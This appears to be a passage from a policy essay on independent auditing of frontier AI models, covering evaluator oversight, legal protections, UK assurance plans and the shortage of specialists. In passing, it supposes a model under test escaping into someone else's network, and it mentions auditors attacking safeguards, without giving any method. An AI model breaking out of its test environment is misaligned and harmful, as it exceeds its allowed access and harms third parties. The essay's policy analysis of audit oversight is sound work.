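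Such a body could find problems that no client has a reason to report. An inspector could compare an evaluator's notes with its published summary, ask why a finding had disappeared, and see whether the evaluator had recorded the same result for three developers. The inspector could also check how the evaluator isolates its tests. The judgement behind a test would be harder to inspect, because AI evaluation has fewer settled methods than accounting. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that both companies and evaluators consider the science inadequate. Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford, told NPR that results become less reliable as evaluators move from a single model to a system of several agents. Two inspectors could therefore disagree about whether an evaluator had been careless or had made a reasonable choice.

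The AI body that supervises evaluators would need supervision too, which the Pentagon neglected in its CMMC scheme. The government could start by approving the body's standards, but someone would also have to check how the body applied them to particular evaluators.

Brundage and colleagues would give auditors and researchers who work in good faith some legal protection if they follow established best practices. That condition matters after the breaches of 2026. An evaluator shouldn't be sued for revealing an embarrassing flaw, but it should probably still be liable if it let a model get into someone else's network. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund public assessments of how good audits and auditors are until a supervisor exists.

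The British government has chosen a slower approach. In September 2025, its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, which planned a consortium to develop a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for people who assess AI, and announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. Starting with skills makes sense because an accreditor can't test for competence until someone has defined it. But a voluntary code gives customers no one to complain to, and a framework for all AI assurance has to cover people who check hiring tools for bias as well as people who test frontier models by attacking them.

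### Are there enough specialists?

Nobody has published a reliable count of the people who could audit the security of a frontier model, and the available figures measure other things. The same British department estimated in 2024 that 524 firms sold AI assurance in the UK, of which 84 specialised in it, but most of them don't work on the security of frontier models. Tom's Guide repeats a film's claim that fewer than 200 people work specifically on AI safety. That looks too low, given that more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed the September letter.

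The organisations that frontier developers invite are few and small. CNBC calls them a handful and names METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. AVERI, which doesn't perform audits, was raising money in January for a staff of 14. If five developers each hosted four teams of six, they would need 120 people at once. Developers have also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets but stop the few experts in a subject from dividing their week between clients.

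Money alone won't produce enough specialists quickly. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, which together averages at least $400 million a year. At $1 million each, that would pay for 400 AAL-2 audits a year, far more than anyone could staff. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, notes that few people have both the technical and governance knowledge needed, and that the companies they would audit often hire them away with lucrative offers. Higher pay for evaluators would help, but developers can raise their offers too.

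Brundage told Kahn that the solution was to build "dream teams" from accounting firms, penetration testers, AI safety nonprofits and universities. Like the consortia that he and his colleagues recommend, these teams would make better use of the people available but wouldn't create more AI specialists. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, has issued guidance that could help newcomers run existing automated tests. But it mostly covers tests of what models can do, so newcomers who mastered it would still need to learn how to attack a safeguard or find a copy of the weights that a developer had forgotten.

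The shortage gives opponents of compulsory audits a serious argument. If a law requires audits before a credible profession exists, companies will have to hire whoever is available, and the public may trust unreliable reports. The European code has an exemption for such a shortage, but an American law without one could lead accountants to accept work they don't understand.

Supporters of a mandate reply that the profession won't appear until someone has to pay for it. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would write testing requirements into federal law. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that the bill would create a market for independent verification and attract engineers, security researchers, auditors and eventually insurers. Most of the expertise is now inside the companies, and people are more likely to leave if they can expect a career elsewhere. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer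 scientist at Brown University, similarly told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model.

Demand could also come from customers, investors and insurers. Brundage told Kahn that insurers might require an audit before covering a developer or a business that relies on its models. An insurer has a strong reason to want an accurate report because it pays if the report is wrong. But it may care only about losses its policy covers, which could exclude a theft of model weights that harms others but not the policyholder.

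A mandate can also produce poor audits. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that companies tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law, and that assessors then find it harder to persuade them to make deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can prevent companies from testing models just for show. Both could be right, because a vague duty to have an audit encourages companies to buy the cheapest one that qualifies, while a specific duty to let a skilled team attack the safeguards is harder to satisfy with paperwork.

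CMMC shows that a mandate can build a workforce, but its assessors had a published list of requirements to learn. No comparable list exists for model safeguards. The Pentagon also suspended CMMC's next phase after many firms had paid to qualify. An AI security researcher deciding whether to leave a well-paid job for an audit firm could reasonably ask how long the new law will last.
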